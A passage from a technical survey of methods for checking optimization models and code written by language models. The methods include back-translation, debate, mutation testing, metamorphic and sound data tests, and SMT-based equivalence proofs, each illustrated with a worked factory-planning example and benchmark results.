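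But the same outline guides both the writing and the checking. If it omits the plant's assembly limit, the formulation may well omit it too, in which case the two outlines will agree. For models that read their data from files, the comparison also ignores specific values, so it can miss a wrong capacity.

### Checking the plan instead of the model

Opt-Verifier has another check that can catch some of these errors. One agent explains the solver's plan in terms of the original problem, and a second judges whether the plan obeys the description and whether a better plan exists. In the reservoir problem without its balance rule, the solver fills every canal to capacity, and the second agent can see that some reservoirs receive more water than they release.

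Large problems can take too long to solve as a test, so the system generates a small data set and solves that instead. In a warehouse example, the plan shipped 90 units to a customer from a closed warehouse. The model evidently did not link the decision to open a warehouse with the decision to ship from it.

Liu and colleagues removed each check in turn, using GPT-4o-mini for all the agents:

| Version | MAMO, complex | IndustryOR |
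|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 66.7% | 45.0% |
| Without the outline check | 55.2% | 29.0% |
| Without the plan check | 53.1% | 41.0% |

They also measured recall on errors that language models had actually made. The outline check found 67% of constraint errors and the plan check 79%. Both did better on variable errors, at 83% and 95%. Recall was high in a further experiment, in which the team randomly deleted or rewrote parts of correct models. But the evaluator compared each of these models with a correct outline, so the results do not show what happens when the outline contains the same mistake as the model.

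A plan check can also miss an error that does not affect the current plan. For example, at profits of 140 and 60 dollars, leaving out the plant's assembly limit does not change the plan. An invented cap of one housing a day is hard to notice because the resulting plan of 1 housing and 7 brackets breaks no rule. To catch the error, the agent would have to find the better plan itself.

*NEMO* (Song, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the agent's judgment with a program. Coding agents independently write an optimizer, which searches for the best plan, and a simulator, which computes the consequences of a given plan. For the plant, a simulator given a plan for 10 brackets would add up 10 assembly hours and report that only 8 are available.

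A simulator is often easier to write than a formulation because it does not have to search. A rule that applies only when a warehouse is open may need an extra constant and a yes-or-no variable in a formulation, but in a simulator it is an ordinary "if" statement. The two programs are therefore unlikely to contain the same technical mistake. But both programs depend on the same description, so if both agents overlook the assembly limit, the simulator will accept the 10 brackets. It will also not reject a feasible plan that an invented cap has made less profitable.

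*NEMO* achieved the best results on most of nine benchmarks. The system also reuses past experience and compares several candidate answers, so these results do not measure the simulator's contribution alone.

VERAS, a system by Ma and colleagues, combines programmed checks with a "challenger" agent that starts without the author's conversation history. The challenger receives the task, the data, the plan and the results of the earlier checks, and looks for a rule that the plan breaks. The full system passed 46 of 107 tasks, compared with a published result of 38 for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same language model, GPT-5.4. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the team used results from the benchmark while developing VERAS.

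VERAS passed five of six hard tasks with the challenger and none without it. Ma and colleagues consider six tasks too few for a reliable estimate of the effect. They also caution that a fresh start removes the shared history but not the underlying model's biases.

### Debate and voting

Agora-Opt, described in *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), gives the same problem to two teams of agents, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. Each team writes a formulation and code, and fixes any crashes. If a program still fails or the two optimal values differ, the teams see each other's work and revise their own, for up to three rounds. If they never agree, the system keeps the solution that changed least in the last round.

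The debate can produce an answer that neither team had at the start. On OPT-Principled, a difficult benchmark, both teams were initially wrong on 34% of the problems. Debate corrected some of these, amounting to 8% of all problems, while a judge that only chose between the two initial answers could correct none of them. Final accuracy was 70% with debate, and 52% or 59% with a judge, depending on the judge.

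However, the teams don't debate if they report the same value. If both leave out the plant's assembly limit, both report 900 dollars and there is no debate. If the profits were 140 and 60 dollars, there would be no debate even if only one team left out the limit, because both would report 700 dollars.

The teams also share a memory of past solutions, which accepts any solution whose code ran, so a silent error can enter it and reach both teams. In one problem, about mixing two brands of paint sold in cans, the teams retrieved the same three past cases, which disagreed on whether to require whole units. One team allowed fractions of a can and reported a cost of 68.06 dollars, while the other required whole cans and reported 78 dollars. The teams swapped positions in the first round, partly because the lower cost looked attractive, and didn't settle on whole cans until the third.

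Lin and colleagues also measure accuracy leniently, counting a value as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. The plant's model with an invented cap of one housing would therefore pass, because its value of 750 dollars is 4% below the reference of 780.

Majority voting is simpler than debate. The system collects several answers and keeps the most common one. This removes occasional errors but reinforces the model's usual reading, whether or not that reading is right. If each of three answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, at least two are wrong about 10% of the time. But if a model misreads a particular description 60% of the time, always in the same way, a vote among three attempts is wrong about 65% of the time.

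A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that n correlated answers are worth:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) estimated a correlation (ρ) of 0.53 between an automatic checker's mistakes on eight answers to the same question, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation between modelling errors may be different, but extra votes quickly lose value when errors are this strongly correlated.

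### Tests written from the description

Zadorojniy and colleagues borrow unit tests from software engineering. A unit test is a short program that runs another program on a known case and checks the result. Their first agent reads the description and writes an interface that specifies the inputs and outputs in terms of the problem rather than any particular formulation. For the plant, the inputs could be the profits and available hours, and the outputs could be the numbers of housings and brackets and the profit in dollars. A model that calculates in another currency can pass if it converts its result to dollars.

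A second agent writes tests from the description and the interface, without seeing a model. One for the plant could look like this:

```python
plan = solve(profits=(120, 90), assembly_hours=8, machine_hours=10)
assert plan.housings + plan.brackets <= 8
assert 2*plan.housings + plan.brackets <= 10
assert abs(plan.profit - 780) < 0.01
```

The model without the assembly limit returns 10 brackets and fails at the second line.

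The tests may be wrong, so a third agent writes an auxiliary model to check them. If the model fails the tests, the system discards both and starts again, without using the failure as feedback. This process took between two and three rounds on average. The tests don't depend on the auxiliary model, but the agent that writes the model receives the tests, so the model can repeat a misreading in them.

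A fourth agent then makes mutants by changing one constraint of the auxiliary model, for instance from x + y ≤ 8 to x + y ≤ 7. A good set of tests should fail the mutant, which testers call killing it. Mutation coverage is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

```
mutation coverage = killed mutants / all mutants × 100%
```

On 97 problems from NLP4LP, with two runs each, coverage was 76% when OpenAI's o1-preview was used for every step and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the auxiliary models. By the paper's formula for sampling error, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points at 95% confidence, so the difference may be due to chance.

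The team changed only one constraint in each mutant because they consider a single change the hardest to detect. They argue that if the tests detect a mutant, they will still detect it after further changes. However, two changes can cancel out. If the plant's assembly limit falls from 8 hours to 7, the best profit drops to 720 dollars, and a test that checks for 780 fails. If the machine limit also rises from 10 hours to 12, the best plan becomes 5 housings and 2 brackets, which earns 780 dollars. A test that checks only the profit would pass this mutant, although its plan needs two more machine hours than the plant has.

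Zadorojniy and colleagues judged the auxiliary models correct for 87 of the 97 problems, mostly by comparing optimal values and otherwise by inspection. The tests seem to have accepted some wrong models among the other ten, unless the system had run out of attempts.

### When the tests are wrong

A test result depends on the tests, the model and the mutation, and any of them can be faulty. Zadorojniy and colleagues set out the combinations, which the table condenses:

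| Tests | Model | Mutation | Result on the model | Result on the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | pass | fail |
| good | good | bad | pass | uncertain |
| good | bad | either | fail | probably fail |
| bad | either | either | uncertain | uncertain |

Some mutations are bad because they do not change the problem. Suppose the plant's model has a redundant row y ≤ 10 and the mutation changes it to y ≤ 11. With the original hours, the mutant allows the same plans as the original model, so it should pass good tests. Such mutants lower the measured coverage even though the tests have missed no error.

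The system is meant to produce the result in the top row, where the model passes and the mutant fails, but bad tests can produce it too. Suppose the test writer and the auxiliary model both omit the assembly limit, so the tests expect a profit of 900 dollars and the model passes. If a mutation then cuts the machine limit from 10 hours to 9, the best profit falls to 810 dollars and the mutant fails. Yet these tests would also reject a faithful model, which returns 780 dollars. High mutation coverage shows that the tests respond to changes in the auxiliary model, but they may still not match the description.

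Testing a model from elsewhere provides some protection, because the model was written without access to the tests. Zadorojniy and colleagues chose nine models written with GPT-4o whose answers differed from the published references, and ran them against tests from the o1-preview system. On inspection, seven models were correct and two were wrong. Both wrong models failed the tests, but so did two of the correct ones.

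Before such a run, another agent adapts the tests to the outside model's names and inputs. This agent sees the model, so it could also change a test's expected result. A user would have to compare the tests before and after the adaptation to rule this out.

For the plant, back-translation and unit tests miss different errors. The table is based on the original profits and a back-translation that goes through the extracted requirements one by one. It lists the test of the plan's hours and the test of its profit separately.

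| Error in the plant's model | Back-translation | Test of the hours | Test that expects 780 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly limit missing | caught | caught | caught |
| x + y = 8 instead of x + y ≤ 8 | caught | missed | missed |
| Invented cap of one housing | missed | missed | caught |
| Assembly limit missing, and the auditor overlooks it too | missed | missed | missed |

Back-translation misses the invented cap because no requirement in the description corresponds to it. The tests miss the equation because the best plan happens to use all 8 assembly hours. A test with profits of 140 and 60 dollars would expose it, because the best plan would then leave some of those hours unused. In the last row, the extracted list has no assembly rule, the hours test adds up only machine time, and the profit test checks for a profit of 900 dollars.

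## Testing how the answer responds when the data change

At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, the plant's best plan is 5 housings for 700 dollars, whether or not the model includes the assembly limit, so checking the plan or its value at those numbers can't reveal that the limit is missing. A test can reveal it by changing the numbers. With only 4 assembly hours, the plant could make at most 4 housings and earn 560 dollars, but the model without the limit would still return 700.

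These tests use the role that the description gives each number. For example, the 8 assembly hours are a capacity, so reducing them can never raise the best profit. The tester can predict this without knowing the correct profit for any set of numbers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking relations among several runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a known answer.

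Knowing the direction is not enough to find a missing constraint, however. The rule that profit can't rise allows it to stay the same, as it always does in the model without the assembly limit. The tester has to know that the value must change, but even a faithful model's value doesn't always change, because some constraints have room to spare.

### ReLoop's threshold

ReLoop, the system of Lian and colleagues, deals with this by making the change extreme. A language model reads the description and lists up to ten constraints that the formulation should contain, along with the number that governs each. ReLoop multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100, or any other number by 0.01, and solves the model again. It then calculates the relative change in the optimal value, where z is the original value and z′ the new one:

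```
r = |z′ − z| / |z|
```

If r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and prompts the language model for a repair. It records a change of 5% to 30% but takes no action. It takes a larger change, or a model that becomes infeasible, as evidence that the constraint is present. ReLoop tests for missing objective terms in the same way, multiplying costs by 0.001 and revenues by 100.

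For the plant, the rule cuts the assembly limit from 8 hours to 0.008 hours. At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, the faithful model's solution is then to make 0.008 housings, and its value falls from 700 dollars to 1.12 dollars. The model without the limit still returns 700 dollars, so r is zero and ReLoop correctly issues a warning.

The solver measures the response, so the verdict does not depend on a language model judging the code. But the list of constraints comes from the same language model that wrote the code. If it left the assembly rule out of both, ReLoop would never test that rule. The test can also miss a constraint with a wrong number. If the model allowed 80 assembly hours instead of 8, cutting them to 0.08 would still reduce the profit to 11.20 dollars, and the constraint would pass.

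Lian and colleagues measured the effect of these tests by adding ReLoop's components one at a time. Both rows of the table include the structured prompt and crash repair.

| Share with the right value | MAMO complex, Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO complex, DeepSeek-V3.2 | RetailOpt-190, Claude Opus 4.6 | RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the data tests | 75.4% | 60.6% | 31.1% | 5.8% |
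| With the data tests | 79.8% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 5.8% |

On MAMO, the tests raised Claude's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, with 11 answers corrected and two right answers made wrong. DeepSeek gained 2.0 points, with four answers corrected and none made wrong. On RetailOpt-190, where most of the programs that ran were already returning wrong values, neither model improved under the strict scoring rule.

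Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. In MAMO's shorter problems, a faulty model is often missing one constraint or cost, while in RetailOpt-190 the constraints are usually present but combined incorrectly. For example, if a program moves stock in the wrong direction as it ages, a hundredfold increase in demand will still raise the cost, so the program passes the test.

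One of ReLoop's safeguards may also limit the gain. To protect correct models from bad repairs, the system undoes any repair that moves the optimal value by more than 4%. At the plant's original profits, adding the missing assembly limit lowers the optimal value from 900 dollars to 780, a 13% change, so ReLoop would undo the correct repair.

### Limits that never matter

Suppose the plant also has a storage limit of 10,000 units a day, and the model includes it. ReLoop's rule cuts the limit to 10 units. The plant can never make more than 8, so the optimal value stays the same and the rule wrongly reports that the storage limit is missing.

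A different threshold would not help, because the change is exactly zero. Li and Hai prove that for every positive threshold, this kind of rule flags some faithful models. With a threshold of zero, it flags nothing. Their proof uses a capacity so large that a thousandth of it is still more than enough, as with the plant's storage.

Such limits are common in practice. Li and Hai's own version of ReLoop's rule flagged 54.9% of 326 faithful models from NL4OPT. Their version covers only the detection step, so the result does not show how many of these false warnings would have led to a harmful repair.

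The original system, ReLoop, can also miss many errors. Zhang and colleagues ran it on language model outputs that they had proved wrong with their own method. ReLoop gave a verdict on 1,109 outputs that allowed extra decisions and passed 1,090 of them. Many of the proved errors were in how a program declared its variables, for instance as continuous instead of whole-number, and changing a capacity or a cost is a poor way to find such errors.

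### Tests that every faithful model passes

Li and Hai replace the threshold with sound tests. A test is sound if every faithful model passes it, so a failure proves that the model departs from the roles in the description. A faulty model may pass too, so passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful. They use six kinds of test, each based on a theorem, plus a simple check that the model maximizes or minimizes as the text requires.

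#### Direction

Raising a capacity leaves every old plan feasible and may add new ones, so the best plan cannot get worse. Raising a requirement removes plans, so the best plan cannot get better. A higher cost cannot improve the optimum, and a higher profit per unit cannot harm it. The argument also holds for models with whole-number variables.

Li and Hai tested this on the bakery chain that must choose which depots to operate. They swapped the Brook depot's capacity of 190 crates with one store's requirement of 110. The faulty model still ran and returned a cost of 3,780 dollars instead of 2,760. But raising Brook's capacity made the model infeasible, and raising the store's requirement made the plan cheaper. Either response proves an error, and together they identify the two numbers involved.

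#### Curvature

In a linear program that maximizes profit, extra units of a resource can only become less valuable as their number grows. With b assembly hours and the original profits, the plant's best profit is

```
v(b) = min(120b, 300 + 60b, 900)
```

Each of the first five hours is worth 120 dollars, each of the next five is worth 60, and any further hours are worth nothing. The three expressions come from the corners of the dual problem, which sets prices on the hours. Changing b changes the value of each set of prices but not which prices are allowed. The best profit is therefore the smallest of the same few straight lines, so its graph never bends upward.

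The test solves the model at three evenly spaced capacities and requires the middle profit to be at least the average of the other two. With 4, 8 and 12 assembly hours, the plant's profits are 480, 780 and 900 dollars. The average of 480 and 900 is 690, which is less than 780, so the model passes. For cost minimization, the middle cost must be at most the average of the other two.

Whole-number models don't have to follow this rule. If the plant could make only whole units, it would earn 720 dollars with 7 hours, 720 with 7.5 and 780 with 8. The middle value is below 750, the average of the other two, even though the model is faithful. Li and Hai therefore allow fractions when they run this test.

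#### Certified crush

This test sets a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very large number. Before using it, the tester makes the same change in a correct reference formulation and uses the solver to confirm that no feasible plan remains. Any model with the same feasible region must then also be infeasible, so the test needs no threshold.

The plant's original problem has no such certificate, because making nothing is feasible even with zero assembly hours. But suppose the plant has promised a customer one unit a day. With zero assembly hours, the faithful model is now infeasible, while the model without the assembly limit still returns a plan, which proves that it is wrong. Setting the storage limit to zero also makes the faithful model infeasible, so the test on that limit doesn't raise a false alarm.

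#### Prohibitive price

If an activity becomes expensive enough, a cost-minimizing plan stops using it. The optimal value must then equal that of the same model with the activity banned. The best plan without the activity costs the same whatever the activity's price, so beyond some finite price, any plan that still uses it costs more.

Setting a product's profit to zero does not work the same way for maximization. If every bracket had to ship with a housing, the plant might make housings even if they earned nothing. Li and Hai instead raise the amount of a limited resource that the product uses.

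This test can find the plant's missing assembly limit if the description gives each product its own assembly time. Suppose a housing earns 140 dollars and a bracket earns 60, and the tester raises the assembly time of a housing to a million hours. The faithful model switches to 8 brackets for 480 dollars, the same result as if housings were banned. The model without the limit ignores assembly times and still returns 5 housings for 700 dollars, but it would return 10 brackets for 600 dollars if housings were banned. Those two results should match, so the difference proves an error that could not be seen from the original value of 700 dollars.

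A computer can't use an infinite price, so the program solves the model at two very large prices and checks whether the values have stopped changing. This can fail when the costs in a problem differ enormously. In a constructed family of models whose costs differed by a factor of ten billion, the test rejected faithful models because prices of a million and a billion were too low. Larger prices fixed this. The guarantee of no false alarms therefore holds only if the prices are high enough for the data.

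#### Zero requirements

In a problem that only minimizes costs, setting all the requirements to zero should make the optimal cost exactly zero. If none of the bakery's stores need any crates, the chain can close every depot and cancel every delivery. A program with one store's demand typed into the code would still include the cost of serving that store. The test does not apply to the plant, which maximizes profit.

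#### Exchange

The last test swaps all the data of two interchangeable products. In the plant's problem, a housing earns 90 dollars and takes 1 machine hour after the swap, while a bracket earns 120 dollars and takes 2 hours. Only the names are swapped, so the best profit must stay at 780 dollars, and the best plan becomes 6 housings and 2 brackets.

Now suppose the program mistakenly multiplies the bracket profit by 10. With the original data, it calculates a profit of 900 dollars per bracket and recommends making 8. After the swap, it calculates 1,200 dollars per bracket, but the machine hours allow only 5 brackets.

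| Model | Original data | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 780 dollars | 780 dollars |
| Bracket profit multiplied by 10 | 7,200 dollars | 6,000 dollars |

The products must have the same kinds of data and appear in the same kinds of constraints. If only housings had a casting limit, swapping the names would change the problem, and a faithful model could return a different value. Li and Hai run the test only after checking for such differences.

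### Errors that the tests cannot see

The faulty bracket profit passes every test that changes one number at a time. Raising the profit from 90 to 100 dollars makes the program use 1,000 instead of 900, so its optimal value rises, as it should. More generally, if a program always multiplies one number by the same positive factor, its responses have the right shape but along a stretched scale. Many unit errors are of this kind. Li and Hai prove that only the exchange test can find such an error if the tester has no reference formulation. The exchange test needs a second product that is truly interchangeable with the first.

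If the program multiplied both profits by 10, even the exchange test would pass, because the value would be 7,800 dollars both before and after the swap. Tests that only compare the model's own values can't detect this uniform scaling, but it doesn't change the plan.

A needless constraint also stays hidden if it never binds on the data the tester tries. Suppose the plant's model contains the extra row y ≤ 10. Doubling the assembly hours doesn't reveal the row, because the machine hours still allow at most 10 brackets. Doubling the machine hours doesn't either, because the assembly hours still allow at most 8. The row matters only when both capacities grow, so a tester who changes one at a time won't find it.

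The tests also miss errors in rules without numbers. When Li and Hai deleted the bakery's rule that Brook can ship only if it operates, their tests found no error. The rule links two decisions, and the text gives no capacity or price for it that the tests could change.

### How many mutants the tests catch

Li and Hai measured recall on 6,947 mutants of the same 326 faithful NL4OPT models. They ran their tests once with a reference formulation and once with only the structure of the model under test. The last row of the table gives false positives.

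| Error in the model | Flagged with a reference | Flagged without one | Flagged by the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization in the wrong direction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Objective term missing | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
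| None (faithful model) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

Recall across all mutants was 44.5% with a reference and 29.2% without one. These totals include 652 mutants with a doubled objective or a redundant row, all of which the tests missed, as the theory predicts.

The threshold rule has much higher recall for most errors, but its warnings are weak evidence of an error. A model with a missing constraint is only about 1.6 times as likely to trigger a warning as a faithful model. The rule flags models with a doubled objective at exactly the same rate as faithful models, so it does not detect that error. In a smaller comparison, some language-model judges also found more mutants than the sound tests, but they wrongly flagged many faithful models.

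The sound tests can find errors that a value match would miss. Of the 1,321 mutants that kept the correct optimal value, the tests with a reference caught 534, or 40.4%. Auditing a model also took little compute, with an average of 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds in total.

Whether the tests catch omissions depends heavily on the reference. When the reference supplied a certificate for the crush test, the tests caught all 270 of the affected omissions. Without a reference, they caught none of the 846 omissions, because the tester has to work out which limits to test from the model itself, and a deleted limit is no longer there. In the plant example, a model missing the assembly limit looks like a faithful model of a plant that has no such limit.

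The higher recall is therefore hard to achieve in practice. Anyone who has a correct reference formulation could compare the model with it directly, or use it instead of the model. For a new problem, the lower figures are the better guide, and they include no recall for the error that this kind of testing is often meant to find.

Li and Hai's full system partly compensates for this. One call to a language model lists the numbers in the description and their roles. A second call writes the formal model using labels from this list instead of the numbers. Before running the solver, the system rejects any formal model that omits a listed quantity, unless that quantity is a share of a total. This check would reject the plant's faulty model if the first call had listed the 8 assembly hours. If the first call had treated the shift length as background information and left it off the list, the check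 would miss the omission.

### When the roles are wrong

The false-positive rate of zero depends on every number having the correct role. In the mutant study, the roles came from NL4OPT's annotations. For a new problem, they come from a language model, which can get them wrong.

Suppose the figure of 2 machine hours per housing is mislabeled as a capacity. The direction test then passes only if raising that figure increases the profit or leaves it unchanged. But if a housing takes 3 machine hours instead of 2, the plant's best profit falls from 780 dollars to 750, so the faithful model fails the test because of the wrong label.

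This happened often when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both assigned the roles and wrote the formulations. Li and Hai's tests flagged 155 of the 562 NL4OPT formulations that returned the right value. A language model and human reviewers then compared each flagged formulation with the text:

| Finding | Formulations |
|---|---|
| The test had found a real error | 5 |
| The role was wrong, but the formulation had another error | 31 |
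| The role was wrong and the formulation was faithful | 119 |

About three quarters of these flags were false alarms. One of the five real errors was a capacity written as a minimum instead of a maximum. The formal model had returned the right value only because the best plan used the whole capacity.

Li and Hai reduced the problem by comparing each number's listed role with where the number appears in the formulation. If the list labels a number as a capacity but the formulation multiplies a variable by it, the system skips the tests for capacities. With this check, the system flagged 13 formulations that had the right value, down from 155. Recall also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%, because sometimes the label is right and the number is in the wrong place in the formulation.

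A stronger language model also helps. When DeepSeek-V4-flash assigned the roles and wrote the formulations, the tests flagged 17 formulations on MAMO's complex problems, and all 17 had the wrong value.

### Questions about concrete plans

*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to turn a large model into small questions that a language model can answer from the description, so it does not need to assign a role to every number. The system writes up to ten programs for a problem, asks these questions about each one, and keeps the program with the best score.

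Some of the questions concern constraints. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three plans that satisfy all the other constraints: one that meets this constraint with room to spare, one that meets it exactly, and one that breaks it. The language model receives the description and the plan, but not the program, and decides whether the plan is allowed. It should accept the first two and reject the third.

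This can expose the invented cap of one housing a day, which many other methods miss. To break the cap, the solver would propose 2 housings and 6 brackets. The description allows this plan, so the language model should accept it, and the disagreement counts against the program. In a similar example from the paper, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but a faulty program divides this by 10,000 and allows only 20. The language model accepts a plan to store 21.

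For other questions, the system takes the optimal plan, hides the value of one variable or the total profit, and asks the language model to work it out from the rest. In the timber problem, the faulty program also counted the storage cost several times for the same stock. Given the purchases, sales and stock levels, the language model could calculate the profit correctly and get a different total from the program's. In a final question, the language model has to solve the entire problem.

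The questions don't target constraints missing from the program, but one may happen to reveal such a constraint. At the plant's original profits, the questions about the machine limit would include a plan of 10 brackets, and the language model could notice that this takes 10 hours of assembly. At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, the solver would instead return a good plan of about 5 housings, so the program could pass every question even with the constraint missing.

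The system raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek's R1. Asking the models for repairs after error messages raised it to 59.1% and 67.9%, respectively. Some of the remaining gain may come from having ten programs to choose from, since the comparison does not include a simple majority vote among them.

The score also serves as a measure of confidence. When a program passed every question, its answer was right 91.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5% with R1, averaged over the benchmarks. But only 34% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 23% of R1's came from programs that passed every question. A user could review these programs less closely, though on IndustryOR about one in five of them was still wrong.

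Abdul Rahman and colleagues trace these remaining errors mainly to shared misreadings. In a shift-scheduling problem, the program used the wrong meaning of "start time", and the language model made the same mistake when it answered the questions. The program passed because the solver's plans were consistent with the language model's answers.

### Models that have to coordinate

Some models have to respond to other models. For example, a retailer and a supplier may need to agree on orders without showing each other their costs. In a common method, a coordinator sends each company a proposed order plan and a set of prices. Each company solves its own model and replies with the plan it prefers. The coordinator averages the replies, adjusts the prices, and repeats this until the plans agree.

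A semantic error may have no effect until the coordinator starts changing its price. If the supplier's program subtracts that price where it should add it, the program still returns the right plan while the price is zero. When the price rises to encourage larger orders, the program offers smaller ones.

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) tests a generated supplier model by running it briefly with a trusted retailer model. It checks whether the supplier offers more when the price rises, whether the supplier's costs rise with order size, and whether the two plans move closer together. It also searches the code for signs of errors, such as a cost that appears in the data but not in the program. A language model then decides whether to accept the supplier model, correct the code or rewrite the formulation.

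In one test problem, a supplier's warehouses receive 25 units of each product every week. The text also mentions a cost for "making products", so the language model added a separate production variable and charged the cost to that. The code looked reasonable and ran, but it let the supplier set production to zero and fill orders from the weekly deliveries without paying the production cost.

The cost check exposed the error by solving the supplier's model for orders of 30 units and then 80. The supplier came out better off with the larger order, although a supplier that only minimizes its costs should be worse off. When the system used evidence from the model's behaviour, it removed the extra variable and the repaired model matched the reference. With evidence from the code alone, the objective value remained 89.9% away from the reference. The check needs only two order levels, so a tester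 could also use it outside a full negotiation.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 40 supply-chain problems, using Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a supplier model as correct if its objective value was within 0.1% of a hand-written model's value for the same proposed plans.

| Version | Correct supplier models |
|---|---|
| Generation only | 45.0% |
| With checks on the model alone | 66.0% |
| With coordination and code checks | 80.0% |
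| With lessons from earlier problems as well | 93.0% |

The final step added almost as much as the coordination and code checks, mainly by preventing mistakes before any test runs. In a separate experiment on 13 problems that checks on the model alone had failed to solve, evidence from the code led to a correct model in four and evidence from behaviour in five. Using both led to a correct model in eight, including two where neither had been enough alone.

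The trusted retailer model was the same in every run, so the results may not carry over to other partners. Short runs also cover only a limited range of orders. For example, a supplier's model can have the wrong overtime cost and still pass if no test order is large enough to require overtime.

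## Proving agreement between requirements, mathematics and code

Tests check a limited number of plans or data sets, so they can miss an error that appears only in others. A proof can cover every plan that two models allow, including plans that would never be optimal.

The usual tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether any values make a logical formula about numbers true. It returns such values if it finds them, and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable if it proves there are none. It may also run out of time without an answer. Gurobi looks for the best plan and works within numerical tolerances, whereas an SMT solver only has to find one plan or show that none exists, and it can calculate in exact fractions.

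To prove that a rule holds for every plan, the user has the SMT solver search for a plan that breaks it. Suppose the question is whether the plant's hour limits already keep production to at most 10 brackets a day. The formula is

```
x + y ≤ 8  and  2x + y ≤ 10  and  x ≥ 0  and  y ≥ 0  and  y > 10
```

The formula is unsatisfiable because x cannot be negative, so the machine limit keeps y at 10 or below. This one result covers infinitely many plans.

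### Searching for a disagreement

Zhang and colleagues built ORSMT to compare a formulation with its code in this way. The system translates the written formulation into exact arithmetic. It also intercepts the program at the call that starts the solver and records the model at that moment, after every loop has run. It then matches the decision variables by name and type, and searches for three kinds of disagreement:

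- a plan that the formulation allows and the code forbids
- a plan that the code allows and the formulation forbids
- two plans, allowed by both models, that the two objectives rank differently

If all three searches prove that no such case exists, the models agree in the sense defined earlier. ORSMT also checks that each model has a feasible plan, because two models without one would agree trivially.

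Suppose the plant's formulation contains the assembly limit and its code does not. The search for a plan that only the code allows becomes

```
2x + y ≤ 10  and  x ≥ 0  and  y ≥ 0  and  x + y > 8
```

The plan (0, 10) satisfies this formula. The SMT solver might return (1, 8) instead, which would also prove the disagreement. The opposite search finds nothing, because every rule in the code is also in the formulation. The two results show that the code is too loose. Neither result depends on the profits, so ORSMT would also find the error if the profits were 140 and 60 dollars, where a comparison of optimal values would miss it.

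Code that swapped the two profits would fail the ranking search, because it would rank a plan of one bracket above a plan of one housing, while the formulation ranks them the other way round. If the code stated the profits in another currency, the ranking would stay the same, but a separate search for unequal values would find that one housing is worth 120 in one model and 1,200 in the other.

Anyone can check a counterexample by adding up the hours. A proof that no counterexample exists requires more trust, because it depends on correctly translating the formulation, capturing the program's model and matching the variables, as well as on the SMT solver itself. Zhang and colleagues built the queries separately for two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The solvers agreed on all 110,366 queries that both decided, but at least one gave no answer on another 266,785.

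*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) reduces this dependence by storing a proof that another program can check. For the row y ≤ 10, the proof consists of the multipliers 1 and 2, because adding the machine limit, 2x + y ≤ 10, to twice −x ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 10. Zhu and Xu compared models written by three language models with reference formulations. Among the models their system could read, it proved at least one disagreement in 49 of 334 from GPT-5.4, 35 of 156 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 of 196 from Qwen3.5. The code ran in all of these cases.

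Like ORSMT's proofs, these hold for one set of numbers. If the plant had 16 assembly hours, the machine limit would already imply the assembly limit, and code that omitted it would agree with the formulation. The same code would be wrong if the hours fell to 8.

### How many pairs the searches decide

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks. Six Qwen2.5 language models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each wrote a formulation and a program for every problem, which gave 18,204 outputs.

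| Result | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation and code agree | 7,867 | 43.2% |
| Formulation and code differ | 1,905 | 10.5% |
| Code failed, or one of the two was missing | 6,145 | 33.8% |
| Undecided for another reason | 2,287 | 12.6% |

About one in five of the decided pairs differed. The last row includes 1,092 formulations in a form that ORSMT does not support and 904 pairs whose searches reached no answer. In most of the rest, the system could not match the variables. Larger language models translated their own mathematics into code more reliably. ORSMT found a discrepancy between formulation and code in 33.2% of the smallest model's outputs and 3.4% of the largest model's.

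The team could compare every constraint in 951 pairs. The code added a restriction in 546 of those pairs, dropped one in 415, and did both in some.

A separate test measured how the searches scale with size. For each problem, the team took the program with the most constraints and ran ORSMT on it with a ten-second limit. ORSMT decided 94.6% of the problems, but this figure depends heavily on most of them being small.

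| Constraints in the program | Problems | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,508 | 100.0% |
| 5–24 | 946 | 99.6% |
| 25–99 | 345 | 99.4% |
| 100–999 | 87 | 82.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14 | 28.6% |
| No program captured | 134 | 0.0% |

Half the problems have no more than four constraints, and the 28.6% is only four problems out of 14. The models companies use are often in that last size range or beyond it.

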